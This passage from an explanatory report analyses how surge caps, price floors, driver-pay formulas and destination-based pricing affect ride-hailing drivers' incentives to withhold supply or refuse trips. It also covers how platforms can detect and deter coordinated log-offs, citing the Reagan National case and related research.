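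A platform rarely knows how many of its drivers would collude. Bai and colleagues tested what happens when a platform guesses wrong, and they recommend assuming that all drivers would collude. In their calculations, this assumption costs the platform little when collusion is rare, while ignoring widespread collusion can be expensive.

### How a lower cap can encourage withholding

Capping the surge can make withholding more attractive in the two-driver game from Schröder and colleagues, even though a cap is the obvious response to a scandal like the one at Reagan National. Suppose there are two customers for the two drivers (D = 2), the base fare is $10, and each extra dollar reduces the number of riders by 3%, an elasticity of about −0.3. Each driver earns $10 if both stay online.

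| Maximum surge | Logging off alone | Logging off together | Staying online while the other logs off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $10.34 | $11.28 | $11.00 | Both log off |
| $5 | $10.63 | $12.75 | $12.50 | Both log off |
| $12 | $10.24 | $14.08 | $16.00 | One logs off |
| $30 | $2.50 | $4.00 | $25.00 | Both stay online |

With a maximum surge of $5, a driver who logs off alone raises the fare to $12.50 and still finds a customer 85% of the time. With a maximum of $30, the fare rises to $25 and the driver's chance of finding a customer falls to 10%.

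Two boundaries follow from the payoffs. Both drivers log off if the maximum surge is below

(1 − 2 × loss per dollar × base fare) / (2 × loss per dollar)

and at least one does if it is below twice that amount. Here the boundaries are $6.67 and $13.33. If each extra dollar drives away 5% of riders or more, both boundaries are zero or negative and withholding never pays.

A platform would rarely want a $30 surge on a $10 fare, since 90% of riders would leave at that price. The more realistic change in the table, lowering the cap from $12 to $5, increases the number of drivers who log off from one to two. But a lower cap also reduces what each driver gains, from an extra $2.75 with a $5 cap to $1.28 with a $2 cap, so a low enough cap may leave too little to be worth the trouble.

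When riders don't react to the fare, a lower cap can have the opposite effect. With an average of 1.5 riders, cutting the cap from $12 to $5 turns the drivers' game from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, and they stay online. But if there are as many riders as drivers, drivers gain from triggering any surge above zero.

A cap can also make it easier for a larger group of drivers to coordinate. In the earlier example with 100 drivers and a 5% loss of riders per dollar, the group earned the most with a surge of $5. With a $12 maximum, only some of the drivers could log off, so they had to take turns or share the money. If the platform caps the surge at $5, all 100 can log off together. They still earn an average of $11.25 each, and nobody has to accept a smaller share for the group's benefit because everyone has the same chance of a trip. However, an individual driver can still earn more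 by staying online.

### What happened after Uber's cap at Reagan National

Uber capped the surge at Reagan National after the news reports. Schröder and colleagues then recorded prices there and at other locations between May 31 and June 25, 2019. They found repeated evening surges at the airport, all of the same height, which they attribute to the cap. The surges did not follow the number of seats on arriving planes, so drivers were apparently still withholding supply, even though the cap had reduced the reward.

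They conclude that limiting the surge is not an effective response and may backfire if demand is highly elastic. The first claim is stronger than the evidence supports. The recordings don't cover a comparable period before the cap, so they can't show whether the surges became less frequent, and in some cases of the two-driver game a low cap does stop withholding. The airport is still good evidence against relying on a cap alone, because the company had chosen this cap in response to the drivers' scheme and the pattern continued.

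### Legal limits on surge fares

Some governments set their own caps, usually to protect riders from very high fares. In July 2025, India's national guidelines raised the maximum from 1.5 to 2 times the base fare (Gandhi, 2025, *Govt permits surge fares of up to 2x base rate*). They also set a minimum of half the base fare outside peak hours. States had three months to adopt the guidelines and could add provisions (Deccan Chronicle, *New Cab Aggregator Rules Allow Fares Up to 2x During Peak Hours*).

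Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai, proposed a stricter limit of 1.5 times the base fare and a maximum discount of 25%, according to Outlook Business' *Maharashtra Govt Issues Draft Rules to Regulate Ride-Hailing Platforms*. *Maharashtra Rolls Out New Aggregator Policy* (Pathak, 2026) reports that the policy the state adopted in July 2026 regulates surge pricing and gives drivers at least 80% of the fare. Uttar Pradesh's own rules took effect in August 2026.

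On a $10 base fare, a cap of 1.5 times the base fare allows a $5 surge and a cap of 2 times allows a $10 surge. In the game with two customers and a 3% loss of riders per dollar, both drivers log off under the lower cap, but only one does under the higher cap. With 1.5 customers who ignore the fare, both drivers stay online under the lower cap, and the higher cap creates a stag hunt. A regulator therefore needs to know how local riders respond to price to tell whether a cap will encourage or discourage withholding.

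Little evidence shows what these limits have done in practice. Uber said in 2019 that capping surge prices reduced drivers' earnings. The claim is plausible, but Uber opposed the caps. A cap also makes prices less effective at rationing cars. After the concert at Madison Square Garden, the fare reached 1.8 times its normal level, which a limit of 1.5 would have prevented.

### Supply and payments that go around a cap

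During California's electricity crisis of 2000–01, a price cap covered only part of the market. The state's grid operator capped the wholesale price at $750 per megawatt-hour, then lowered the cap to $500 in July 2000 and $250 in August, but neighboring states had no such cap. According to a memo that lawyers for the energy trader Enron wrote that December, the price at a trading hub in the Pacific Northwest reached $1,200 on December 5 while California's cap was $250. Traders could therefore buy power in California, which was short of electricity, and sell it outside the state for almost five times as much.

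Some of the power also came back to California as imports. In an emergency, the grid operator would pay more than the cap for imports to avoid a blackout. In a scheme they called Ricochet, Enron's traders bought power in California a day ahead, sent it to a partner outside the state, took it back for a small fee, and sold it to the grid operator as an import. This made the power eligible for a price above the cap, although it was no scarcer than before.

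In June 2001, federal regulators extended price limits to spot sales across the western states, which removed most of the reward for moving power over the border. Power prices had already begun to fall and continued to fall that summer, though lower gas prices, conservation and long-term contracts also helped.

Ride-hailing drivers can avoid a surge cap by switching to another app. If Uber capped the surge at an airport and Lyft did not, drivers who used both could log off together and come back on Lyft first. Riders would then find fewer cars on Uber when they most wanted one. A cap works better if it covers every service the same drivers can use.

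A cap on fares may not cover other payments that riders make to attract a driver, even though these work much like a surge. In September 2026, India's consumer protection authority fined the operator of Rapido, a ride-hailing company, 1 million rupees for misleading advertisements. Hindustan Times' *‘Captains not accepting rides, try adding more'* (2026) reports that the authority also criticized Rapido's fare prompts, its price slider and its requests for tips before a ride was confirmed, because they could pressure riders to pay more. The authority's complaint was about this pressure, not about breaking a surge limit. But if an app asks riders for more money whenever drivers refuse, drivers can raise the payment by refusing. A regulator that wants an effective cap should apply it to everything a rider pays to get a car.

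### A floor that stops price cycles

A floor removes price cycles by preventing the low prices that they depend on. In the price-cycle model from the previous section, drivers log off together when the price is low and return when it is high. Yu and colleagues derive the necessary floor by counting drivers. If a cycle repeats, every driver who arrives during it must find a rider before it ends, but drivers accept trips only in the part of the cycle when the price is falling. The share of time that they spend online is

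maximum rise / (maximum rise + maximum fall)

If the price can rise and fall equally fast, drivers are online half the time, so while online they need twice as many riders per unit of time as they would at a steady price. The price must therefore drop at some point to a level where demand is at least double its usual rate. If a floor keeps the price above that level, some drivers are left over in every cycle and the cycle can't repeat.

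In the worked market, one driver and five riders arrive per unit of time, and 5 × (1 − p) of those riders want a trip at price p. That is one rider at the steady price of 0.8 and two at 0.6. Any floor between 0.6 and 0.8 removes the stable cycles. The floor has to stay below 0.8 because a higher price would leave too few riders for the drivers who arrive.

The speed limits change the answer.

| Speed of the price | Demand needed while drivers are online | Range for the floor |
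|---|---|---|
| Rises twice as fast as it falls | 1.5 times normal | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Rises and falls equally fast | 2 times normal | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Falls twice as fast as it rises | 3 times normal | 0.4 to 0.8 |

Letting the price fall faster therefore allows a lower floor, because drivers spend less of each cycle online.

The theorem also requires pickups to be reasonably short. If the price rises and falls equally fast and eliminating the riders' wait would at least double demand, a suitable floor may not exist. Yu and colleagues consider such a large increase in demand unlikely where riders wait only a few minutes.

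The model's prices leave out a base payment that covers the driver's costs for the trip, so a designer has to add it when converting the result into an actual fare. Suppose one unit in the model is $20 and those costs are $8. The steady fare is then $16 + $8, or $24, and the lowest useful floor is $12 + $8, or $20, which is only 17% below the steady fare. A rule that allows discounts of 25%, like Maharashtra's draft, would permit fares as low as $18 and would not rule out the cycle. India's minimum of half the base fare would be much too low if the base fare were the same as the steady fare.

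### What a floor costs and what it leaves open

In the worked example, the floor replaces the price cycle with a steady price. This cuts riders' surplus by more than half, because they no longer get the very cheap trips. Drivers gain more than riders lose, and riders who used to find no car while every driver was offline also benefit.

A high floor also causes a problem when too many drivers gather in one place. The platform would normally cut the price to find riders for them. With a floor of 0.6, two riders request a trip for each new driver, so the surplus shrinks by one driver per unit of time. With a floor of 0.7, it shrinks half as fast. Ten surplus drivers then take 20 units of time to clear instead of 10, and people who would have paid 0.6 or 0.65 go without a ride while drivers sit idle. A floor near the bottom of the range is therefore better, with a small margin for errors in the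 estimate of demand.

The right floor also changes during the day. If only two riders arrive for each driver on a quiet morning, the steady price is 0.5. A floor of 0.65, which works in the evening, would then attract just 0.7 riders per driver, and the crowd of waiting drivers would grow until some gave up and left. The platform needs to estimate the floor separately for each place and time.

The theorem covers only the simple strategy in which all drivers leave at one agreed price and return at another. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated collective strategies might still work under a floor. They focus on the simple one because it matches news reports and forum posts, and because drivers who have agreed on the two prices need no further communication, since the app shows them when to leave and return.

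A floor also does little about withholding that doesn't depend on a low price. At Reagan National, the base fare was already a floor, and drivers profited by raising the price above it. A floor doesn't prevent a single coordinated absence just before a concert ends either, when a crowd of riders is about to arrive and the drivers don't need to repeat the cycle.

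## Structuring pay so that accepting work is the best choice

A single driver in a busy city has little effect on the surge but can choose which trips to take, where to wait and when to log on. If two trips take the same time but pay very different amounts, a driver earns more by refusing the lower-paying one, and the rider who requested it waits longer.

*Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ma, Fang and Parkes, 2018) describes several ways drivers choose more profitable trips. Some turn off the app near the edge of a surge area and drive across the boundary, which drivers call "chasing the surge". Drivers near a stadium decline trips shortly before a game ends because they expect the fare to rise. Drivers also refuse trips to quiet suburbs, where they would wait a long time for the next passenger. When the app hid the destination, experienced drivers phoned the rider to ask,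 and canceled if the trip wasn't worth taking.

Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018) studied an outage that hid Uber's map of surge prices from some drivers in ten cities. Seeing the map explained 10% to 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves, and it raised their revenue on surged trips by up to 70%. Drivers who move to a surge area help the riders there, but if the fare jumps at a line on the map, drivers on the cheaper side will turn down the riders next to them.

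Most of these drivers are not gaming the price in the sense used so far, since they would behave the same way even if their absence didn't affect it. The remedy is to adjust the relative pay of trips so that a driver who accepts every trip earns at least as much as one who picks and chooses. Economists call such a rule incentive-compatible, meaning that the behavior its designer wants is also each agent's most profitable choice.

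### A short trip and a long trip

Ride-hailing companies at first used multiplicative surge, in which a 2x surge doubles the pay for the whole trip. Additive surge instead adds a fixed dollar amount, whatever the trip's length. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) presents the theory behind Uber's change from multiplicative to additive surge. Nazerzadeh worked at both Uber and a university.

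Whether a surge multiplies pay or adds a fixed bonus matters because a driver's pay depends on the surge when the trip begins, even if the surge ends during the trip. For example, if ordinary pay is 50 cents a minute, a ten-minute trip pays $5 and a 40-minute trip pays $20. A 2x surge adds $5 to the short trip and $20 to the long one. If half the trips were short and half were long, a fixed bonus of $12.50 per trip would cost the platform the same.

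If a surge has ten minutes left, a 10-minute trip and a 40-minute trip both use up the rest of it, but the longer trip keeps paying the surge rate for another half hour. If the surge has hours left, the longer trip uses up four times as much surge time as the shorter one.

| Surge remaining | Trip | Surge time used | Extra pay per surge minute, 2x | Extra pay per surge minute, $12.50 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
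| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | $0.50 | $1.25 |
| 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | $2.00 | $1.25 |
| Several hours | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | $0.50 | $1.25 |
| Several hours | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | $0.50 | $0.31 |

Suppose the app offers a driver the short trip with ten minutes of surge left. If the driver refuses, either the long trip comes up five minutes later or no trip comes up before the surge ends. After the surge, the driver averages 30 cents a minute, counting the time between trips.

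| Driver's earnings over 45 minutes | 2x multiplier | $12.50 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the short trip | $20.50 | $28.00 |
| Refuse it and get the long trip | $40.00 | $32.50 |
| Refuse it and get nothing | $10.50 | $10.50 |

Refusing is more profitable if the chance of getting the long trip is above about 34% under the multiplier, or above about 80% under the bonus.

The bonus does worse in a surge that lasts for hours, because drivers have a reason to refuse long trips. Garg and Nazerzadeh prove that when conditions never change, accepting every trip is a driver's best choice if pay is proportional to trip length. This remains true with an added bonus if the bonus is no more than the pay for a trip that lasts the average wait for a request. In this example, a five-minute wait makes that limit $2.50. A larger bonus may still work, depending on the mix of trips. They suggest that multiplicative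 surge may be preferable when a platform expects high demand all day.

### The formula, and a test on rides in Austin

For a city that switches at random between surge and ordinary conditions, Garg and Nazerzadeh derive a payment of the form

pay = rate × trip length + adjustment × chance that conditions have switched by the end of the trip

The rate and the adjustment each have one value for trips that start in a surge and another for trips that start outside one. In one of the paper's examples, ordinary periods last four times as long as surges. If a surge lasts 15 minutes on average and an ordinary period lasts an hour, the chance that a trip starting in a surge ends outside one is

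0.8 × (1 − e^(−5 × trip length in hours))

That is 12% for a two-minute trip, 45% for ten minutes and 77% for 40 minutes, and it never exceeds 80%. The extra pay grows quickly at first and then levels off, so a flat bonus comes close to it. A flat bonus pays more than the formula for very short trips and less for long ones.

Garg and Nazerzadeh prove that payments of this form can always make it most profitable to accept every trip during a surge, and every ordinary trip up to a certain length. Longer ordinary trips are harder, because a driver who takes one may miss the next surge. Drivers will accept all of them only if ordinary earnings are a large enough fraction of surge earnings. Below that fraction, drivers do better to decline some long trips and wait for a surge, whatever the payment rule for ordinary trips. Reducing very high surge earnings may therefore do more to get long ordinary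 trips accepted than any change to the pay for those trips.

The theorem applies to a driver who knows each trip's length, can refuse without penalty, and doesn't care where the trip ends. To test the idea on real trips, Garg and Nazerzadeh used public data from RideAustin, a nonprofit ride-hailing company in Texas that paid a multiplicative surge. They analyzed 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers between February and April 2017. For each trip, they looked for a second driver who had just finished a ride nearby and was still free, and compared the two drivers' earnings over the next 90 minutes. The difference in earnings estimates how much accepting the trip was worth.

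As the surge multiplier rose, trips longer than the median became more valuable to drivers, but shorter ones did not. Even at high multipliers, drivers would often have earned more by refusing a short trip. The researchers then recalculated every payment with an additive surge that cost the same in total at each surge level. Under this rule, trips of all lengths became more valuable as the surge rose, and short trips in a high surge gained about $15 per hour.

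The researchers recalculated past payments, so the results don't show how drivers in Austin would have responded to the additive version. The records also include only trips that drivers accepted. If anything, this strengthens the finding about short trips, since drivers had presumably refused some that were even worse. When the researchers altered the data to make surges common and very valuable, neither kind of surge balanced short and long trips correctly.

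### Pricing the destination

A trip also determines where the driver ends up. Ma and colleagues propose spatio-temporal pricing, in which the price depends on the trip's origin, destination and starting time. They illustrate the need for it with the end of a Super Bowl.

At 9:50 p.m., ten minutes before the game ends, two drivers are at the stadium and a third is in a nearby neighborhood. Every ten minutes of driving or waiting costs a driver $10, and stopping work early costs $5 for each ten minutes given up. A pricing rule based only on current riders sends both stadium drivers away at fares of $20 or less. One of them keeps at most $5 after costs, but could keep $25 by refusing the trip and waiting for a $50 fare from the crowd. Refusing would also put the car to better use, because it would go to a rider willing to pay $100.

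Spatio-temporal pricing keeps both drivers at the stadium and sends the third there with a passenger. After the game, a ride to the nearby neighborhood costs $75, and each driver keeps $50 for the evening. Under the simpler rule, the same ride would cost at least $100, but no car would be at the stadium to provide it.

The rule sets each price as

price = cost of the trip + value of one more driver at the origin − value of one more driver at the destination

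The value of one more driver is the amount by which total welfare would rise if the platform had an extra driver at that place and time. Suppose the third driver ignores the plan and stays away from the stadium. The platform recalculates at 10 p.m., and an extra driver at the stadium is now worth $70. One who reaches the nearby neighborhood at 10:10 is worth −$5, because there is nothing left to do there except stop early. One who reaches a more distant area at 10:20, when the planning period ends, is worth nothing. The prices are

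nearby: $10 + $70 − (−$5) = $85

distant: $20 + $70 − $0 = $90

A driver at the stadium keeps $70 after costs from either trip, so they have no reason to refuse one in the hope of getting the other. The driver who stayed away loses $10 from that point on.

Ma and colleagues prove that accepting every dispatch is an equilibrium at each moment, even after some drivers have departed from the plan. This means a driver can't gain by refusing as long as the others accept from then on. They also prove that no rule with the same efficiency and fairness properties can make accepting the best choice regardless of what other drivers do.

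To calculate these prices, the platform must know:

- where and when every rider in the planning period will want to travel, and the most each would pay
- where and when every driver will become available
- how long each trip takes and what it costs a driver

Drivers must know all this too, or know that the platform has it right. The proof also assumes that riders leave if no car comes immediately, and that drivers have the same costs, work until the end of the period and don't mind where they finish. The guarantee covers only drivers, so riders may still gain by misstating what they would pay.

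### Learning the prices week by week

The hardest item on that list to estimate is what riders would pay. Yu and Ma (2024) explain why in *Iterative Network Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms*. A platform that usually charges $20 for a trip knows roughly how many riders would accept $19 or $21, but not $10 or $30. It may have charged $30 during a storm, but it can learn little from that about an ordinary morning. Riders also respond slowly, and some may give up a monthly parking pass only weeks after a lasting price cut. What riders would pay also differs by neighborhood and hour.

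Yu and Ma therefore adjust prices by trial. In their example of a morning rush, 10 riders a minute want to go from a residential area to downtown, 20 a minute want to travel within downtown, and nobody wants a ride to the residential area. The platform has 240 drivers. Trips between the two areas take 20 minutes and trips within downtown take 10. For simplicity, driving costs nothing.

| | Surge set by origin only | Adjusted for destination |
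|---|---|---|
| Fare, residential area to downtown | $92.10 | $36.65 |
| Fare within downtown | $0 | $9.16 |
| Riders per minute from the residential area | 1 | 4 |
| Riders per minute within downtown | 20 | 8 |
| Driver's pay per minute, going back and forth | $2.30 | $0.92 |
| Driver's pay per minute, staying downtown | $0 | $0.92 |

When the surge depends only on a trip's origin, downtown has so many drivers that the fare there falls to zero, while few drivers return to the residential area. Total welfare is 72% of its maximum. The best prices treat a driver in the residential area as worth $18.33 more than one downtown. A platform that knew the demand at every price could calculate this figure. A platform without that knowledge can use iterative network pricing. It starts with a difference of, say, $1, lets the usual surge balance riders and drivers, and observes the result for a week.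 If drivers still earn more for their time in one place than the other, it adjusts the difference again.

With dozens of neighborhoods, the platform has to choose all the adjustments at once. It uses the number of trips, drivers' earnings and riders' sensitivity to small price changes to predict how the surge in each area will respond, then changes the adjustments to bring earnings closer to equal everywhere. Yu and Ma prove that if the same conditions recur every week, the process converges to nearly optimal prices.

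They simulated it for Chicago's 77 community areas between 7 and 8 a.m. on Wednesdays, using demand estimated from public trip records for early 2020. Before any adjustment, drivers could earn over $120 an hour after costs on trips from some North Side neighborhoods and lose as much as $15 an hour on trips starting downtown. After 13 weekly updates, total welfare had risen from 82.0% of the optimum to 99.8%, and drivers earned $19.65 an hour everywhere.

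A second simulation let conditions change from week to week, as they did in 2019 and 2020. In the first 25 weeks, welfare under the adjusted prices rose from 80% of the optimum to over 95%, while welfare under pricing by origin alone stayed at around 80% to 85%. When the pandemic shutdown cut trips from over 12,000 an hour to about 2,000, welfare under the adjusted prices stayed above 80% and returned to over 95% within a few weeks. Yu and Ma left out five days with large conventions, for which they suggest a separate set of adjustments.

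The Chicago results show that a platform could learn good prices from weekly records. They don't show whether real drivers would accept the trips, because the simulated drivers follow every instruction, including orders to drive somewhere without a passenger. Drivers could also skew the weekly records by staying offline, as they could with Uber's forecasts. This probably wouldn't be worthwhile, since they would give up a morning's work for a small adjustment a week later, but a forecast that updates every few minutes would be easier to exploit.

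### One driver or a group

These guarantees cover only drivers acting alone. Garg and Nazerzadeh take the surge as given, so their result doesn't apply to drivers who can create one. The surges at Reagan National seem to have been additive, and drivers still profited from logging off together.

Ma and colleagues go further, because their platform recalculates prices when a driver departs from the plan. A single driver can't gain by changing the price, even at a small station, but a group can. Suppose driving costs nothing, and three drivers are at a station where four riders are about to arrive. The riders are all going to the same place and would pay $40, $30, $12 and $6.

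| Drivers who leave before the riders arrive | Price | Total fares | Each driver's share if all three split the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6 | $18 | $6 |
| 1 | $12 | $24 | $8 |
| 2 | $30 | $30 | $10 |

The price equals the value of one more driver, which is the most that any rider left without a car would have paid. A driver who leaves on their own earns nothing, so no driver has a reason to leave without an agreement. But if the drivers share the money, each of them gains when two leave.

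Ma and colleagues do guarantee that no group of riders and drivers can do better by leaving the platform and arranging rides among themselves, but this doesn't prevent withholding. To profit from leaving, the three drivers would need riders to join them at a higher price, and even the rider willing to pay $40 would rather pay $6. When drivers withhold, the platform itself charges the higher price, so the drivers don't need to recruit riders.

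The model also leaves out the easiest form of the trick, in which drivers in an airport lot log off, log back on two minutes later and collect the fares themselves. In the model, drivers who stop work can't return for the rest of the planning period, so those who leave the station can profit only if the others share the fares with them. Destination-based prices therefore don't replace the measures against coordinated log-offs.

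### When the forecast is wrong

A driver who waits at the stadium earns nothing until the crowd comes out. If overtime delays the crowd by ten minutes, the driver loses that time and has less reason to follow the platform's plan next time. Ma and colleagues designed a platform that recalculates after a driver departs from the plan, but they left uncertainty about riders to later work.

Cashore, Frazier and Tardos (2022) take up that problem in *Dynamic Pricing Provides Robust Equilibria in Stochastic Ride-Sharing Networks*. Their model has two kinds of randomness. Some events, such as bad weather or a big public event, affect many riders and drivers at once, and the platform prepares for them with a tree of possible scenarios. Individual riders and drivers also make unpredictable choices, which largely average out in a big city.

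In each period, the platform observes which scenario has occurred and where the drivers actually are, then recalculates prices. Cashore and colleagues prove that with this recalculation, the amount a driver can gain by refusing work shrinks towards zero as the market grows. Total welfare is close to its maximum in every outcome where no driver can gain much.

They also tested a version that sets prices for each scenario in advance and ignores where drivers have gone. It has one good equilibrium, in which drivers follow the platform's suggestions, but it can also have equilibria that achieve very little of the possible welfare. For this reason, Cashore and colleagues argue that deterministic pricing of the kind Ma and colleagues studied is not robust. The criticism applies best to prices fixed at the start. Spatio-temporal pricing recalculates when drivers depart from the plan, though not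 in response to unexpected riders.

Recalculation corrects for events that the platform considered possible, but it doesn't help if the platform has their probabilities wrong, because the model assumes that everyone knows them. The guarantee is also weakest in small markets. At a station with ten drivers, one unexpected passenger matters, and a driver may still gain by refusing a trip.

### What platforms have adopted

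According to the March 2021 version of Garg and Nazerzadeh's paper, Uber had begun replacing multiplicative surge with additive surge for drivers. The map in the driver's app showed a dollar amount for each area instead of a multiplier. Uber adjusted the amount for very long trips, which a flat bonus would underpay. A single number per area was also easy to show on a map, whereas the exact formula would give a different extra payment for each trip length.

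Uber had also separated what riders paid from what drivers received. A rider's fare could rise with the length of the trip while the driver got a flat bonus. This let the company address drivers' reasons for refusing trips without changing the prices that balanced supply and demand. Garg and Nazerzadeh show that in their model a platform can first choose riders' prices and then find payments that make drivers accept the resulting trips. A later section on disclosure covers what drivers lose when they can't see how the two amounts relate.

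Better pay for unpopular trips also makes it safer to tell drivers where they are going. In January 2020, Uber was showing drivers in California the destination and estimated pay before they accepted. Lyft had experimented with paying drivers for the drive to the pickup, because without that pay a short trip with a distant passenger is hardly worth taking.

Full spatio-temporal pricing is harder to adopt, and in 2024 Yu and Ma still described the difficulty of estimating demand as a main obstacle. However, taxis have long charged extra for some suburban trips, and upfront fares make it easy to price each destination separately.

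Setting driver pay separately from rider prices could also reduce the reward for withholding. In the earlier two-driver game with an average of 1.5 customers, both drivers would stay online if riders still paid up to $12 extra but drivers received at most $3 of it. Drivers across town would then have less reason to come when the shortage was real, and the platform would keep the other $9. Garg and Nazerzadeh report that, in practice, platforms paid drivers roughly the same share of the fare during surges as at other times, so a surge that drivers created would still have raised their pay.

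## Detecting induced shortages and responding to them

The pay rules in the previous section don't stop a group of drivers from creating a surge, so a designer also needs to find where drivers do this. Outsiders can usually see only the fare. In June 2019, Schröder and colleagues tried to find induced shortages from fares alone.

### Searching 28 million fare estimates

The researchers requested fare estimates from Uber's data service every 2 to 30 seconds for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents. Of these routes, 63 started at airports, 23 at convention centers, 12 at train stations and 39 elsewhere in cities. They recorded each route for three to seven days and collected about 28 million estimates in total.

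Heavy traffic raises a fare even without a surge, so the researchers first had to subtract the base fare. Uber's service gave them the pickup fee, the rates per minute and per mile, and the expected time and distance, but not tolls or airport fees. They assumed that these charges were constant on each route and equal to the smallest amount left after subtracting the known charges from each fare estimate. If the estimates for a route exceeded the known charges by $4 to $16, for example, the method would treat $4 as tolls and airport fees and the remaining $0 to $12 as the surge.

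This method assumes that the surge on every route falls to zero at some point during the recording. If drivers kept a surge going throughout, the method would mistake its lowest level for a toll. In the simulated airport lot, full cooperation kept the fare permanently high, and this method would have missed most of that increase.

At Reagan National, Schröder and colleagues also checked whether passengers could have caused the evening surges. They estimated demand from each arriving plane's landing time and number of seats. They averaged seats and surges over five minutes, then shifted one series against the other to allow for the walk from the gate. Between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., the two series matched best at delays of 5 and 38 minutes, but even then there was no apparent relationship. Slow traffic explained the rush-hour surges, because it keeps drivers busy for longer.

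Seats are a rough measure of demand, because some planes are half empty and more passengers may want a car late in the evening, when trains run less often. The result also doesn't fit well with the drivers' own account, because log-offs timed to landings should have produced some relationship. Perhaps planes landed so often that drivers always had a landing to time their log-offs to.

For the comparison between cities, the researchers used only the speed of price changes. They divided each minute's surge by the base fare and calculated the change from the minute before. On a $16 base fare, a surge that jumps from zero to $8 is a change of 0.5. If the $8 surge is already in place and traffic adds 20 cents to the base fare, the ratio changes by only 0.006. For each route they then fitted

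distribution of changes = w₀ × no change + w₁ × narrow bell curve + w₂ × wide bell curve

The three weights add up to 1. Both curves are centered on zero because the researchers assumed that the price doesn't change on average. The narrow curve describes slow changes caused by traffic, and the wide one describes sudden changes in the surge. The fitting procedure finds the weights and widths that make the recorded changes most likely. The wide curve's weight measures how often the surge jumps, and its width measures how large the jumps are. For example, a weight of 10% means the surge jumps in about six minutes of every hour.

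Johannesburg and Brussels had no significant surge activity, and San Francisco had large but infrequent surges. Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, Chennai and two locations in New York, one of them a train station, had large, frequent surges, as at Reagan National. These places also had series of short surges, especially in the evening.

Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity doesn't prove that drivers created all the surges, and that confirming it may require observing the supply of drivers directly. The fit ignores the order and timing of the changes, so it can't distinguish a coordinated log-off from the effect of a few ordinary trips starting and ending in a small zone. Most of the surges that Chen and colleagues recorded in 2015 were also short, and drivers probably didn't stage most of them. The search also had only one confirmed case to use as a model, and no set of locations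 known to be free of withholding, so its false alarm rate is unknown. It takes little effort and can help investigators choose where to look, but its results are too weak to justify accusing anyone.

### What only the platform can see

Lior Zalmanson says in *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted* (Youn and Theodorou, 2019) that only Uber can detect these patterns with near certainty. A platform has records of when each driver logs off and returns, and often of where the phone is, but each record can also have an innocent explanation.

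| What the platform sees | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Many drivers log off within a minute | An app fault, a lost phone signal or a prayer time | Look for the same drop in other lots, and on evenings when a surge would bring in little |
| Phones stay in the waiting lot | Drivers are eating, resting or using another app | Compare the length of the absence with each driver's usual breaks |
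| Drivers return just after the fare rises | The surge attracted them, as it should | Recalculate the surge with these drivers counted as available, and see whether it disappears |

If each of 100 drivers takes a break about once every two hours, fewer than one logs off in an average minute, so 20 logging off in the same minute must have a common cause. The checks help establish whether that cause was the fare. Location is the least reliable of the three records because a driver who closes the app completely may stop sending it, and the platform then knows only where the phone was before and after the absence.

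A platform could also test experimentally whether drivers would still log off if it didn't affect the price, which is the first section's test for gaming. In randomly chosen weeks, the pricing rule would count anyone who had logged off in the lot within the past ten minutes as still available. Drivers would still take ordinary breaks, but those withholding would soon notice that logging off no longer changed the fare.

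The same change could become permanent, and it doesn't require accusing any driver. Its drawback is that the count includes some drivers who really are unavailable. If each driver takes one break every two hours, about eight of 100 drivers log off in any ten minutes. Under the simple surge formula, with 100 riders and a maximum surge of $20, counting those eight would make the surge up to $1.60 too low. Drivers could also get around the change by staying offline for 11 minutes, but that gives riders more time to leave and other drivers more time to take their trips.

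None of this would catch drivers who stay online in the app. Zalmanson's team found cases in 2016 and 2017 in which drivers coordinated over the internet to avoid certain areas and create a surge there. To detect that, a platform would have to look for a zone that empties while available drivers wait just outside it.

### Paying drivers to stay online

Tripathy and colleagues compare two ways to stop collusion under the threshold rule described earlier. One is a bonus on every trip for drivers who stayed online after their previous trip. To remove the reason to collude, it has to be

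bonus per trip = drivers' total pay when colluding / trips when everyone is online − ordinary pay per trip

In the earlier example with 80 drivers, about 72 trips an hour bring in $719 when everyone is online, and collusion raises total fares to $1,000. If drivers keep 80% of every fare, colluding pays the group $800, so the bonus has to be about $3.12 a trip to match that. The platform would then collect $719 an hour and pay out $800, losing $81. With collusion, it would have earned $200.

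Tripathy proves that the bonus is worth paying only if riders spend at least as much in total when all drivers are online as when drivers collude. If the number of drivers is fixed and they get the same share of every fare, this condition fails wherever collusion is a problem, because drivers collude only if it raises total fares. The bonus can be worth paying when drivers get a larger share of surge fares than of other fares.

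| | Drivers' pay per hour | Platform's income per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone online, no bonus | $575 | $144 |
| Collusion | $612 | $68 |
| Everyone online, 51-cent bonus | $612 | $107 |

In this case the bonus recovers about half of what the platform loses to collusion.

### Locking drivers out after they log off

The other remedy is a freeze, which keeps drivers from logging back on for a set time after they log off. Tripathy proves that a long enough freeze makes collusion unprofitable. Under the shortest freeze that works, colluding drivers earn exactly what they would earn by staying online. In the model, the freeze does the platform no harm, because drivers who aren't colluding never log off.

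For a driver whose time is worth $20 an hour, a 36-minute freeze costs $12, which cancels the gain from a $12 surge. This holds only for a driver who would otherwise have been earning. At an airport where time offline counts towards a place in the queue, drivers also have to lose that place for the freeze to cancel the gain, because many of them would have been waiting anyway.

A shorter freeze may be enough to break up a large group, because it rewards drivers who ignore the agreement and stay online. With two requests a minute, a two-minute absence leaves them about four trips, a ten-minute freeze up to 20, and a 36-minute freeze up to 72. But if drivers logged off for two minutes despite the threat and couldn't return, they would turn a brief induced shortage into a real one, and riders would suffer.

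The freeze is weaker against drivers who take long turns offline. In the example with 80 drivers, each member of the group already spends an hour offline between trips, so a 36-minute freeze would change nothing. Under the model's equations, the freeze would have to last a little over two hours. Even that figure assumes that colluding drivers log off after every trip. They could instead stay online for several trips and then take a longer break, and the surge would continue as long as no more than 40 were online at once.

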